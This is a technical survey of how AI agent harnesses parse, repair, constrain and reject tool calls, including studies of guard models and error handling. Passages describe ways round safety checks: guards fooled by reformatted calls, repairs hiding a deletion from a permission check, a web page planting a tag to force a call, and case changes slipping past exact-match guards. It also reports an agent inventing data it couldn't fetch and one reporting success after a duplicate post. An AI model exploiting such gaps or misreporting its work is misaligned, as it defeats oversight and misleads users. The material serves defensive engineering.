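INTACT, the researchers' repair tool, works on calls that were correct when the model emitted them, so it only has to deliver them unchanged. It sends the command by a route that the faulty hop doesn't parse. For Claude Code's Bash tool, it saves the command in a file and has the shell read the file. For PowerShell, it can encode the whole script so that the wrapper passes it on as one block. If no such route exists, it refuses the call and tells the agent what did not run. Adding more quotation marks, the obvious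 alternative, often only means that the next parser changes the call instead. In a test with deliberately introduced faults, adding quotation marks to every argument fixed 3 of 30 changed calls.

INTACT refuses commands that contain a multi-line program when the shell is `cmd.exe`, Windows' older shell, because `cmd.exe` treats the first line break as the end of the command. In a test of Qwen Code with this shell, 30 of 31 such commands ran an empty program instead.

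When a path has two faulty hops, INTACT has to repair both. With one way of starting PowerShell, repairing both fixed all 69 failures, while repairing only the wrapper fixed 31. Repairing only the step after the shell fixed none, so a developer who tried that repair alone would conclude that it didn't work.

The 79.2% recovery rate comes from a benchmark of paired tasks that are the same except for one value, such as a name with quotation marks in it. A pair counts as lost if the agent completes the harmless version and fails the other. The researchers replayed the recorded actions of 173 lost pairs in which a call had changed, repairing only the faulty hops, and 137 then succeeded. As a control, they replayed 187 lost pairs in which no call had changed, and none succeeded, which is strong evidence that the repair affects only path failures. Of the 36 pairs that INTACT didn't recover, 22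 failed at an action that no hop had changed, and in 12 the agent had already given up after a misleading error.

Outside the benchmark, INTACT rerouted 3,577 commands in the recorded Claude Code sessions, typically adding 4 milliseconds to each. Without it, 227 of those commands would have changed. INTACT is also part of a company's desktop agent for Windows. When the researchers replayed 9,032 program calls from that agent, 197 changed without INTACT and none changed with it.

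In one test, the tool result showed the model the command it had sent, the command that arrived, and the hop that had altered it. Two Qwen models did no better with this information than without it. The model can change only the text it writes, and its next attempt passes through the same faulty hop.

This kind of repair creates a new difference between the approved text and the text that runs. If INTACT replaces a deletion command with an instruction to read a file, a guard that checks only the replacement won't detect the deletion. Yang and colleagues therefore require the harness to apply its permission rules to the original command, as their version for Claude Code does. The repair is safe only if it changes how the command is delivered without changing the command itself.

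### Guards that react to how a call looks

Some guards are themselves language models that judge whether a proposed action is harmful. They can read a call correctly and still give a different verdict when the same action appears in another form. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, tested this by rewriting the calls in two safety benchmarks:

```
JSON:    read_file  {"path": "notes.txt"}
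Python:  read_file(path="notes.txt")
Shell:   read-file --path notes.txt
```

A program produced the Python and shell versions, then parsed each one back to confirm that the tool and arguments were the same. The user's request and the earlier conversation also stayed the same. As a control, the researchers measured how often a guard's verdict changed after trivial edits, such as adding spaces at the end of the call.

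The general-purpose models from leading companies hardly reacted, and no error rate for Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash moved by more than 3.4 percentage points. Most of the guards built specifically for agents did much worse. These are the results for harmless actions on one benchmark, AgentDojo:

| Guard | Harmless actions blocked in JSON form | Change in shell form |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 points |
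| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 points |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | No change |

TS-Guard is the clearest case because it performs well on JSON and was designed to judge single steps. It blocked 196 harmless actions in shell form that it had allowed in JSON. It also caught more of the harmful ones, but its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to harmful and harmless actions, fell from 0.90 to 0.83, so it had become worse at telling them apart, not just more cautious. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent normally judge whole plans or sequences of actions and were already weak on this task, so their results are better evidence of instability than of how they perform in their intended use.

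StepGuard comes from the same group as TS-Guard and was also trained on JSON calls, but it barely changed. Its training included different actions in the same context, which may have made it focus on the action itself. Because they tested only five specialised guards, Demirkiran and Ernstberger don't claim to know the reason.

Most of these errors block harmless calls, which is less dangerous than approving harmful ones. They still weaken security if users get so many false alarms that they switch the guard off. A developer who chose TS-Guard for its 8% false-alarm rate would see it block 29% of harmless actions once the agent wrote them as shell commands.

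A parser of about forty lines removes the effect for the experiment's rewritten calls by converting each one back into JSON before the guard checks it. This works because every command in the experiment corresponds to one declared tool with fixed arguments. A coding agent's own commands often combine several programs, use variables or contain whole scripts, and these have no equivalent JSON call.

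## Constraining the model's output to a valid format

In constrained generation, the serving stack blocks every token that would break the tool-call format as the model generates a call. This prevents malformed calls, so no repair is needed. But it can also turn a call that would have failed with an error into a valid one to which the model assigned a very low probability.

### Choosing each token

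At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the serving stack picks one. To constrain the choice, software first compiles the tool's schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which texts are valid. It then does the following for each new token:

1. Check every token to see whether the text so far plus that token could still grow into a valid text.
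2. Set the probability of each token that fails the check to zero.
3. Rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to 1, then pick a token.

Let *L* be the set of valid texts, *x* the text so far, and *p*(*t*|*x*) the model's probability for token *t*. The allowed tokens *A*(*x*) and the new probabilities *q* are:

```
A(x)   = { t : x + t + z is in L for some text z, which may be empty }

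q(t|x) = p(t|x) / (sum of p(u|x) over every u in A(x))    if t is in A(x)
q(t|x) = 0                                                otherwise
```

The token that ends the reply passes the check only if *x* is already a complete valid text. The model therefore can't generate that token halfway through an object.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that takes the number of passengers as an integer. Without a constraint, the model might write `"2"` or `"two"`. Suppose the text so far is `{"passengers": ` and the model has these invented probabilities:

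| Next token | Model's probability | Can the text still become valid? | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| `2` | 0.36 | Yes | 0.90 |
| `3` | 0.04 | Yes | 0.10 |

The constraint prevents the most likely mistake, which was starting a string instead of an integer. It doesn't make the number correct, and in this example one call in ten still books three seats instead of two. Anthropic's page overstates the guarantee when it says the response always contains `2` in strict mode, because the schema guarantees only an integer.

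The result is worse when none of the valid options is what the model was going to write. Suppose a deletion tool accepts only two folder names, `drafts` and `reports-2025`, and the model is about to name a folder called `reports`:

| Text so far | Next token | Model's probability | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"folder": "` | `reports` | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| `{"folder": "` | `drafts` | 0.20 | 0.20 |
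| `{"folder": "reports` | `"` | 0.99 | 0 |
| `{"folder": "reports` | `-2025` | 0.01 | 1 |

Both words pass the first check because each begins a valid name. After `reports`, the only valid continuation is `-2025`. The constrained model therefore generates a call to delete `reports-2025` in 80% of runs. Without the constraint, it would write that name in only 0.8% of runs (0.80 × 0.01). In most runs it would write only `reports`, and a validator would reject the call.

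Rescaling one token at a time also differs from choosing among complete valid calls. If the model always closes the string after `drafts`, the two valid names have overall probabilities of 0.008 and 0.20. Rescaling those would give `reports-2025` a probability of only 3.8%. Token-by-token rescaling can't do this because it selects `reports` before it reaches the improbable ending.

A valid folder name such as `drafts` can still be the wrong one, so the model needs a way to decline. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that a model may make up values when it tries to fit unrelated input into a schema. It suggests telling the model to return empty parameters or a fixed sentence instead. The schema has to allow that answer, for example with a folder value that means "none of these".

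### Strict modes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both constrain a tool's arguments if the developer sets `strict` to true in the tool's declaration. OpenAI's function calls are normally valid JSON even without this setting, but they may not match the schema. Anthropic's strict mode guarantees a valid tool name and arguments that follow the schema. Anthropic has a separate setting for JSON replies. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the grammar for those replies doesn't apply to tool calls, so if a developer turns on only that setting, tool calls are still unconstrained.

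Each company supports only part of the JSON Schema standard and returns an error for the rest:

| Feature of the schema | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Optional arguments | Refuses them, but a required argument may accept `null` | Allows up to 24 across all strict schemas in a request |
| Undeclared arguments | The schema must forbid them | The schema must forbid them |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Supports them, except in fine-tuned models | Refuses them |
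| Schemas that contain themselves, such as folders within folders | Supports them | Refuses them |
| Size | Up to 5,000 properties and 10 levels of nesting | Up to 20 strict tools per request, and a limit on the size of the compiled grammar |

These differences affect safety checks. If a payment tool's schema limits the amount to a maximum of 100, OpenAI can enforce the limit while the model writes the number. Anthropic rejects the schema, so the developer has to remove the limit and check the amount in the tool's code.

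Moving a tool from one provider to the other can also cause errors. In place of optional arguments, OpenAI uses arguments that accept either a value or `null`. Anthropic allows at most 16 arguments with such alternative types across the strict schemas in a request, because they make the grammar take a lot of computation to compile. An application that sends 17 of them in one request would work with OpenAI but fail with Anthropic.

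Most published tools would need changes first, because the registry schemas that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz surveyed all allow undeclared arguments. OpenAI's strict mode also refused all 80 of their requests with tools whose schemas used `oneOf`, a keyword for a choice between alternatives, while its default mode accepted the same schema. An application that handles the error by turning strict mode off will keep working, but without the guarantee.

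The same study found that OpenAI's strict mode made every call complete. This follows from the mode's rule that every argument must be required. Anthropic's strict mode allows optional arguments, so one would not expect the same result from it.

Requiring a setting such as `dry_run` removes the conflict between defaults, though the model can still choose the wrong value. If the developer allows `null`, the tool has to interpret it, and the conflict returns.

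### What vLLM and Dynamo enforce

Servers for open models vary more. vLLM's global switch for strict tool calling is on by default, but in automatic mode vLLM constrains the output only if a tool is marked as strict and the parser supports the feature. If the application requires a call or names the function, vLLM always applies a constraint.

According to an earlier version of its documentation, vLLM accepted the `strict` field but ignored it so that applications written for OpenAI wouldn't break. Such an application would have received no error. A developer who moves between servers or runs an old version therefore can't take a successful request as proof that the field works.

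According to vLLM's source code, marking one tool as strict also requires calls to the other tools to have the right tags and a declared tool name. The arguments in those calls are normally unconstrained, but for GLM-4.7, vLLM limits them to the declared argument names and basic types.

The grammars for some models are looser than "strict" suggests. The grammar for a format that vLLM calls HYV4 requires every required argument to be present but accepts any text as its value, so a number field could contain the word "two". The Kimi K3 grammar requires at least one argument if the schema has any required ones, but it doesn't check that all of them are present, and it allows the same argument twice. Different parsers handle a repeated argument differently. A harness using these models therefore still needs to validate the finished call.

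XGrammar, the library that builds many of these grammars, normally requires properties in the order the schema lists them, which lets it rule out duplicates and missing fields. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* describes an option that allows any order but removes both checks. With this option on, an object with two copies of `a` and no `b` passes even if both are required, because the grammar only counts the entries. NVIDIA's serving framework Dynamo offers the same option for tool arguments and leaves it off by default.

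Dynamo has a stricter default than vLLM. According to NVIDIA's *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*, Dynamo tries to constrain every request with tools and uses the declared schema unless a tool sets `strict` to false. A tool declared without a `strict` field can therefore produce constrained calls on Dynamo and unconstrained ones on plain vLLM.

Dynamo also falls back without an error in several cases. If it has no grammar for the chosen parser, it runs the request with ordinary parsing. If it can't represent part of a schema, it relaxes that part. When Dynamo runs models through TensorRT-LLM, another NVIDIA program, TensorRT-LLM ignores the constraints by default. These fallbacks keep applications running, but a developer who never tests for enforcement won't notice that it's been lost.

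### When an opening tag forces a call

An agent can't constrain a whole reply to the format of a tool call, because sometimes it should just answer the user. XGrammar lets the model write freely until a trigger appears, such as the tag that opens a tool call. The text must then match the format of one of the declared tools until the call is complete, when the model can write freely again.

The trigger responds to the characters of the tag, whatever the sentence around them means. Suppose a user asks how this model starts a tool call, and the model begins its answer with "It starts with OPENING-TAG", using the real tag. In the grammar that vLLM builds for GLM-4.7, the name of a declared tool must come next. The model may have these invented probabilities:

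| Next token | Model's probability | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A full stop | 0.980 | 0 |
| `read_file` | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| `run_command` | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| All other tokens | 0.016 | 0 |

The model was about to end the sentence, but the constraint now forces it to finish a call. In a quarter of cases that call runs a command, and the grammar allows any text in the `command` argument. Without the constraint, the reply would have contained only a tag, and a parser would have had no call to run. The danger of quoted calls described earlier came from the model writing out a whole call, whereas here the tag alone is enough.

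This example follows from the published rules, not from a reported incident. The rules have no exception for a tag inside quotation marks or a code block, and the documentation for vLLM and XGrammar doesn't cover quoted tags. In vLLM's grammars for the models HYV4 and PLaMo3, the trigger opens a list that must contain at least one call.

A web page could exploit this if a user asks the agent to quote it. The page would need only the opening tag, so a filter that looks for complete tool calls would miss it. The attacker would have less control than with a complete quoted call, since the model would choose the tool and arguments, but the rest of the page could still influence those choices.

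XGrammar can also trigger on a special token instead of characters, with the same benefit and limit as a parser that checks for that token.

Another solution is to block the tag wherever a call shouldn't start. vLLM's grammar for Kimi K3 keeps the model's markers out of its answer text and allows calls only in a separate part that follows. For GLM-4.7, the grammar blocks the opening tag during reasoning if it covers the reasoning and at least one tool isn't strict. This also stops a parser from running a call that the model drafted in its reasoning and then rejected. The drawback is that the model can't show the user its own markers, even when the user asks about them.

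### Replies that still don't match the schema

A strict mode can't finish a call that reaches the token limit. Both providers list this as an exception and also let a refusal override the schema. Anthropic marks a refusal with the stop reason `refusal`.

Constrained generation makes a truncated call easy to mistake for a complete one after repair. The truncated text is always the beginning of valid output, so a program that closes the open strings and brackets will usually succeed. Schema validation does not catch a shortened path if the path is the last argument. Because OpenAI generates arguments in schema order, a developer could place a short required argument after the path. If the output were cut off inside the path, that argument would be missing and validation would reject the repaired call.

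In JSON mode, OpenAI's stop reason may also not show that the output was cut off. Developers can supply stop sequences, pieces of text that end generation when the model writes them. OpenAI reports `stop` both for these and for a normal ending. If a stop sequence occurs inside an argument, the arguments may be incomplete despite the normal stop reason.

Constraining the output can cause a reply to hit the token limit. In 2024, Willison, a developer who blogs about language models, quoted an explanation from OpenAI's side that failures in strict mode are "rarer but more catastrophic". The model can keep writing valid text without closing the JSON object, so the user waits and pays until the reply hits the token limit. The explanation still recommended strict mode in 99% of cases.

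Anthropic has an exception that gives no warning. If a schema limits an argument to a list of values, Claude may return one of them with different capitalization, and the response still ends normally. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing such values and avoiding lists in which two values differ only by case. This can create a security gap when one component checks the call and another runs it. A guard that blocks `Delete All` by exact match would let `Delete all` through to an executor that ignores case and would run it.

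Nor does the constraint protect a finished call from a gateway that rewrites it later.

### Do constraints make answers worse?

Researchers and developers disagree about whether a required format lowers the quality of a model's answers. It could do so by forcing the model to write text it assigns a low probability, as in the folder example, because every later token then builds on that text. A format can also make the model answer before it has worked anything out, for example when the schema contains only a number.

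The usual reply is to constrain only the final call. XGrammar's documentation includes a grammar that lets the model reason freely before it writes any constrained text, and Anthropic doesn't apply its grammars to Claude's thinking. The model can then decide what to do before the constraint applies. This solves the problem of answering too early, but it doesn't help if the schema has no value for the model's decision.

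Field order can matter too. In Anthropic's strict mode, the model writes required arguments before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. If a developer puts an optional `explanation` before a required `decision`, the model still writes the decision first, so the explanation can't inform it. Making both fields required restores the intended order. Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation, because requesting step-by-step reasoning in a field may lead to a refusal.

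A mismatch between the prompt and the grammar may also make answers worse. vLLM recommends describing the required format in the prompt, so that what the model would naturally write is close to what the grammar allows. NVIDIA warns that if the prompt still lists the tools but the grammar bans the markers needed to call them, answers may contain awkward phrasing or fragments that look like tool calls. NVIDIA gives no measurements and says the effect depends on the model and the workload.

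Experiments on this question are easy to bias. The rating test by Gros and Gleave showed that a strict parser can miss many replies that a permissive one reads. Constrained generation would therefore look much better in a study that counted unreadable replies as wrong than in one that used a permissive parser. The comparison is also unfair if only one version of the prompt describes the format or leaves room for reasoning.

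The format can affect quality even when the software doesn't block any tokens, as it did when Tang and Zheng had Llama 3.2 write its calls as text. A test of constrained generation therefore has to keep the format the same and change only whether the software enforces it. For tool calls, it should also count rejected calls separately from valid calls that do the wrong thing, since a constraint can reduce rejections while increasing valid but wrong calls.

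## Deciding when to repair, reject or ask again

Constrained generation doesn't prevent every malformed call, and many servers don't use it. When a malformed call arrives, the harness can repair it, reject it, or return an error so the model can try again. Internet engineers have argued about the same choice for more than forty years.

### The robustness principle and its critics

*DoD standard Transmission Control Protocol* (1980), an early specification of a basic internet protocol, advises programmers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". Engineers call this the robustness principle. The early specifications were imperfect, and programmers interpreted them differently, but their programs still had to communicate.

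Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) argue in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* that programmers took this advice too far. They point to an early wording that excuses technical errors only "where the meaning is still clear". Whether the meaning is clear depends on which other messages the sender could have meant, so one can't judge it from a single message. In the deletion call `["budget, 2026]`, the missing quotation mark could belong after `budget` or after `2026`, because the tool accepts a folder with or without a year. They propose the rule "Be definite about what you accept", under which programmers should write a grammar for valid input and generate the parser from it. They also warn against using regular expressions on nested structures, as some repair programs do as a last resort.

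*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) is more concerned with long-term effects. If receivers silently accept a mistake, whoever made it never finds out, new receivers have to accept it too, and it becomes part of the protocol in practice. Harn's developers let this happen to some extent when they dropped their tag rule because weaker models kept breaking it. Thomson and Schinazi recommend returning explicit errors to whoever made the mistake. The Internet Architecture Board published their document with broad but not unanimous approval, since some engineers doubted that the advice applies everywhere. The advice also assumes that someone can update the faulty software.

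A harness developer usually can't retrain the model. But unlike an ordinary network program, a model can read an error message and write a better call a few seconds later.

Agent developers reply that errors hurt an agent's performance. According to Cursor, a failed tool call can be "extremely harmful to a session". The model often corrects itself, but the error stays in its context, uses up tokens and makes later decisions worse, and sometimes the agent gets stuck. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that called `check_sim_status`, a tool that only the customer could use. The agent got an error saying that the tool didn't exist, but it made the same call ten times in a row and reached its error limit. In another run, software checked each call first and asked the model to correct and reissue any invalid one. The model then told the customer what to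 do or passed the case on, and solved the task. Both runs rejected the invalid calls, so the comparison supports better error handling more than it supports repair.

The large gains in *Beyond Prompts* also don't show whether repairing a call is better than rejecting it, because the scores combine rules that silently correct arguments, rules that return an error, and rules that block a call until the agent has completed an earlier step.

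The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Thomson and Schinazi don't object to a format that allows several ways of writing the same thing, provided the specification defines each one exactly. A harness that documents and tests a rule for stray commas has extended its format in this way. Guessing where a string was meant to end is different, because no rule can recover the missing information.

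### What a wrong repair costs

Let *q* be the probability that a repair produces the call the model intended, *H* the cost of a wrong action, and *c* the cost of asking again. A repair has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*H*, so it is worthwhile only if:

```
(1 - q) H < c
```

Suppose *q* is 0.98 and asking again costs $0.05 in tokens and waiting time. Reading the wrong file wastes a step worth $0.10, and a wrong payment costs $200. These prices are invented.

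| Tool | Expected cost of repairing | Cost of asking again | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 0.02 × $0.10 = $0.002 | $0.05 | Repair |
| Make a payment | 0.02 × $200 = $4.00 | $0.05 | Ask again |

Repair breaks even when a wrong action costs $2.50. Repairing the payment would be worthwhile only if *q* exceeded 0.99975, meaning that fewer than one repair in 4,000 was wrong.

The rule assumes that asking again works. Suppose instead that each new attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the harness allows *n* attempts, and abandoning the task costs *F*. The expected cost of asking is then:

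```
c (1 - (1 - r)^n) / r  +  (1 - r)^n F
```

With *r* = 0.6, *n* = 3 and *F* = $1, this comes to about $0.14, which raises the break-even point to about $7.10. Even if all three attempts failed, the cost would be $1.15, well below the $4 for repairing the payment. The formula is optimistic because it treats attempts as independent, when a model that has just failed often fails again in the same way.

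Developers also rarely know *q*. Showing with 95% confidence that it exceeds 0.99975 would take about 12,000 repairs without a mistake. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the software made 24 repairs in 5,000 decisions. At that rate, 12,000 repairs would take 2.5 million decisions. So for expensive actions, developers will almost never have the evidence to justify a repair that could change a value.

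The average *q* doesn't apply when an attacker can influence the model's text, because the attacker will choose an input that the program repairs wrongly. For that input *q* is close to zero, so the rule becomes *H* < *c*. With the values above, even the file read fails this test. A harness that reads untrusted pages should therefore repair less than one that works only on its user's own files.

### A handling procedure

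The rule leads to a procedure like this:

```
handle(raw, stop_reason, tool):
    log raw and stop_reason
    if stop_reason signals a cut, or a string or bracket is open:
        return an error that says the call was incomplete
    call = strict_parse(raw)
    if that fails:  call = strict_parse(value_preserving_repairs(raw))
    if that fails and tool is reversible and no untrusted text is present:
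        call = strict_parse(other_repairs(raw))
    if there is still no call, or call doesn't fit the schema:
        return an error that the model can use
    ask the guard, or show a person this call
    if approved:  run this same call
    log each repair and the executed call
```

An agent has to check whether a call is incomplete before attempting any repair, and it can't rely on the stop reason alone. Wrongly rejecting a complete call adds one more request. BitFun's partial file writes are a reasonable exception when the file is new.

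The procedure always allows repairs that preserve values, such as deleting a stray comma outside a string. It allows other repairs only if the tool changes nothing or the harness can undo the change, as with an edit to a file that has a saved earlier version. It doesn't allow them in a call that sends an email, because the harness can't undo that.

When the harness runs a repaired call, it can tell the model about the repair. In Parekh and colleagues' bomb-defusal game, if the software could still identify the action, it carried it out and put a warning in the model's next input. This needs no extra request and gives the model a chance to notice a wrong repair, though the warning would come too late to stop a payment.

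A person who approves calls should see the repaired call, with any changed values marked, and the executor should run exactly that call. When an agent runs unattended, its harness should treat an unanswered approval request as a refusal.

The log should include the raw text, the stop reason, the values before and after each repair, and the call that ran. Without the stop reason, developers may be unable to explain a failure. Xie and colleagues couldn't always tell whether an incomplete reply had reached its token limit, because some of their older runs hadn't saved the stop reason. The raw text can contain passwords and customer data, so the log needs the same protection as that data.

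Researchers have tested some of these steps, while others rest on engineering judgement:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Reject incomplete calls | Follows from JSON's grammar, but the effect on agents' work is untested |
| Allow value-preserving repairs | Judgement |
| Limit other repairs to reversible tools | Judgement, based on the cost rule |
| Run the same parsed call that the guard checked | Tested by Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, with no successful attacks |
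| Refuse a call that can't reach the program unchanged | Tested by Yang and colleagues as part of INTACT |
| Show a person the call that will run | Judgement, by extension from the shared parse |
| Log what the program received | Yang and colleagues showed that logs without it lead to wrong diagnoses |
| Return a specific error | Tested, mostly on errors other than malformed JSON |

### Errors that a model can use

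*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared four kinds of error message in 50 small text-adventure games. A model had four attempts at writing a plan of up to four commands. A validator ran each plan and reported the first invalid command.

| Content of the error | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The validator's original message | 14 | 8 |
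| The position and text of the invalid command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in JSON | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from listing the valid commands. Pointing to the mistake helped little, and JSON was hardly better than prose.

For a tool call, the equivalent is to list the argument names, their types and any permitted values. *FlowMind* (2026) uses an error prompt of this kind, which includes the failed call, the error, the correct function signature and the number of retries so far. In a game, any command that leads to the goal is a good one, but for a tool call, a list of alternatives can do harm. If a deletion tool rejects the folder `reports` and the error message lists `drafts` and `reports-2025`, the model may pick one of them, as it might under constrained generation. For destructive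 tools, the error message should also include the option to stop and ask the user.

An error for a truncated file write could look like this:

```
write_file did not run. The reply reached its output limit
inside the argument "content".
Required arguments: path (text), content (text).
Write a shorter first part, then add the rest with append_file.
```

This message tells the model that nothing happened, why, and what to do differently. A stray quotation mark would need a different message, since advice to shorten the text wouldn't help.

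### How delivery changes recovery

Where an error appears in the conversation can matter as much as its wording. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used three kinds of error. The model should repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct the value if the error names a bad one, and stop and tell the user if access is forbidden.

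In the first experiment, each model was tested in 720 conversations, which combined 60 invented scenarios with every kind of error and four ways of delivering it. When the error stayed in the tool's result, as in most harnesses, five of the six main models retried a call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases and corrected a bad value in 2% to 80%. When a note in the user's message replaced the failed call and its result, the same five models almost always did the right thing.

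Removing the failed call can be dangerous because the model may keep calling tools after errors it can't fix, as Llama-3.1-8B did. Adding "Do not call any tool again" didn't make it stop in any of 60 cases, but putting a new user message after the failed call made it stop in 59 of 60.

A second experiment therefore compared two versions of the conversation with the same note and guidance. One removed the failed call, as before, and the other kept it and put the note in a new user message afterwards. Keeping the call raised the share of correct responses by 3.9 percentage points among the smaller models and 5.3 among the larger ones. This gain came from the Llama models and disappears when two of them are excluded. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the ordinary tool result, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% with the new message.

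On 30 failure points from real coding sessions, the new message raised correct responses by 34.4 points over the ordinary tool result, for both models tested. These points came from only six sessions. The effect on whole tasks was less consistent:

| Test | Result with the new message |
|---|---|
| ToolMaze, tasks with explicit tool errors | 14.2 points more successes for models of 7–8 billion parameters, 10.5 for those of 32–70 billion |
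| Loud/Quiet, 24 tasks with several turns | No measurable change |
| Coding agent without access to its data | Reported the problem in all 12 runs, compared with 67% and 50% for the two models otherwise |

In the last test, the agent without the new message sometimes invented the data it couldn't fetch and saved it to a file.

Part of the gain came from the guidance, which told the model whether to retry, correct the call or stop. The software had to infer the kind of error from its text and gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A version that knew each error's kind did 17 to 19 points better, even though it put its guidance in the tool result. A harness that rejects a malformed call also knows the kind of error, because its own parser found it. The study covers failures reported by tools, though, so its numbers may not apply to malformed JSON.

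The note creates a security risk because it moves text from a tool into a user message, which models normally give more authority than tool output. An attacker could therefore put instructions in an error. A harness can reduce this risk by writing the note from its own error codes instead of the tool's text.

Very small models can also become more likely to repeat a call after it fails. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models had four possible actions, the average probability of choosing the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the context, regardless of the reported result. Replacing the text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat the call didn't help. Deleting the failure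 altogether made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because the model then had the same context that had led to the mistake.

Woo and colleagues found that keeping the failed call did much less harm to larger models. When the note was in a new user message whether the call was kept or removed, removing it lowered correct responses by 3.8 and 1.9 points. Anthropic's advice to return the invalid JSON to the model is therefore reasonable for large models, but a harness for very small ones should describe the error instead.

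### Retry limits and repeated actions

A harness needs a limit on retries, since a model can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times, according to Woo and colleagues. In 15 of Ray and Goyal's games, with the original error message, raising the limit from four attempts to eight produced no extra wins. With the full message, Llama-3.1-8B won 9 games with four attempts, 11 with six, and no more with eight. Two or three retries therefore seem a sensible default for malformed calls, provided each attempt gives the model something new, such as a higher token limit or a more specific error.

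The retry limit should count failures of the same task, even if the calls differ. A detector that checks only for identical calls can miss a model that keeps trying to write the same oversized file, because each attempt may be cut off at a different character.

When a call reaches the retry limit, the harness should stop retrying and report what failed. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* describes a system that logs the failed call and moves on, which works if later steps don't depend on that call. A default action, such as the automatic cooperation in the experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, would be dangerous in an agent that can make changes outside the conversation.

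Asking again is safe when the parser rejected the call, because nothing ran, but not after a timeout, when the tool may have finished without the harness receiving a response. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. The request timed out, and the model checked the list of posts before trying again. The original request then went through late, so the announcement appeared twice, and the model reported success.

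An idempotency key prevents this if the service supports it. The key is a label that identifies an operation, and the service carries out only one request with a given label. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the call:

```
key = hash(agent, type of action, content, time period)
```

A retry may get a new key because the model has reworded the announcement or because the next time period has begun. It is safer for the harness to assign a key when the operation begins and reuse it for every retry. If the service doesn't accept keys, the harness can check whether the action has already succeeded, but a delayed request can still go through after the check, as happened on LinkedIn.

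When a reply contains several calls, the error message should also list the ones that ran. Otherwise the model may resend the whole group to correct a file name in one call, and repeat a payment that another call already made.

### Testing a parser

Most of the faults in this area are easy to reproduce once someone thinks to test for them. A basic test needs a collection of valid calls and a collection of replies that only quote a call:

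```
for each valid call:
    for each cut before its last character:
        expect an error
    for each way of splitting it into fragments:
        expect the same result as for the whole text
    for each kind of damage:
        expect an error or the original values, within a time limit
for each reply that only quotes a call:
    expect no call
```

Testing a cut at every character takes little compute. The arguments `{"path": "notes.txt"}` have 21 characters, so there are 20 places to cut, and a strict parser should reject all 20 results. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz used ten cuts to find the parser that turned 12 into 1. In a format with a closing tag, a cut just before the tag leaves complete arguments, and the developer has to decide whether to accept them.

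Streaming tests can't cover every split, because those 21 characters can be divided in 2²⁰ ways (about a million). Sending one character at a time, trying every split into two fragments, and adding some random splits should find most faults. The collection should include repeated arguments, which exposed the fault in vLLM's streaming parser, and several calls whose fragments alternate.

Damaged versions of valid calls test more of the parser's code than random text, which most parsers reject at once. Useful damage includes missing quotation marks, unescaped quotation marks inside code, stray commas and double encoding. The values should contain brackets, commas and backslashes, so that a repair that ignores string boundaries will change them. A time limit catches search patterns that hang.

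The test should count rejected calls, correct repairs and wrong repairs separately. The share of repairs that are correct estimates *q*, but only for the kinds of damage included in the test. Malformed calls from the log give a better estimate, if someone can determine the intended call.

The quoted calls should include a warning against running a command, an example in documentation, a passage copied from a web page, a draft in the model's reasoning, and an opening tag on its own. Testing with real calls in ordinary text shows how many each restriction wrongly rejects.

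Finally, the guard's parser and the executor's parser should receive the same text, including repeated keys and keys that differ only in letter case. Developers should rerun all these tests whenever they change the model, the serving stack or a parsing library. Cursor treats any unknown tool error as a bug in its harness. Developers should treat a sudden rise in repairs the same way, because it may be the only sign that a parser no longer matches its model's output.
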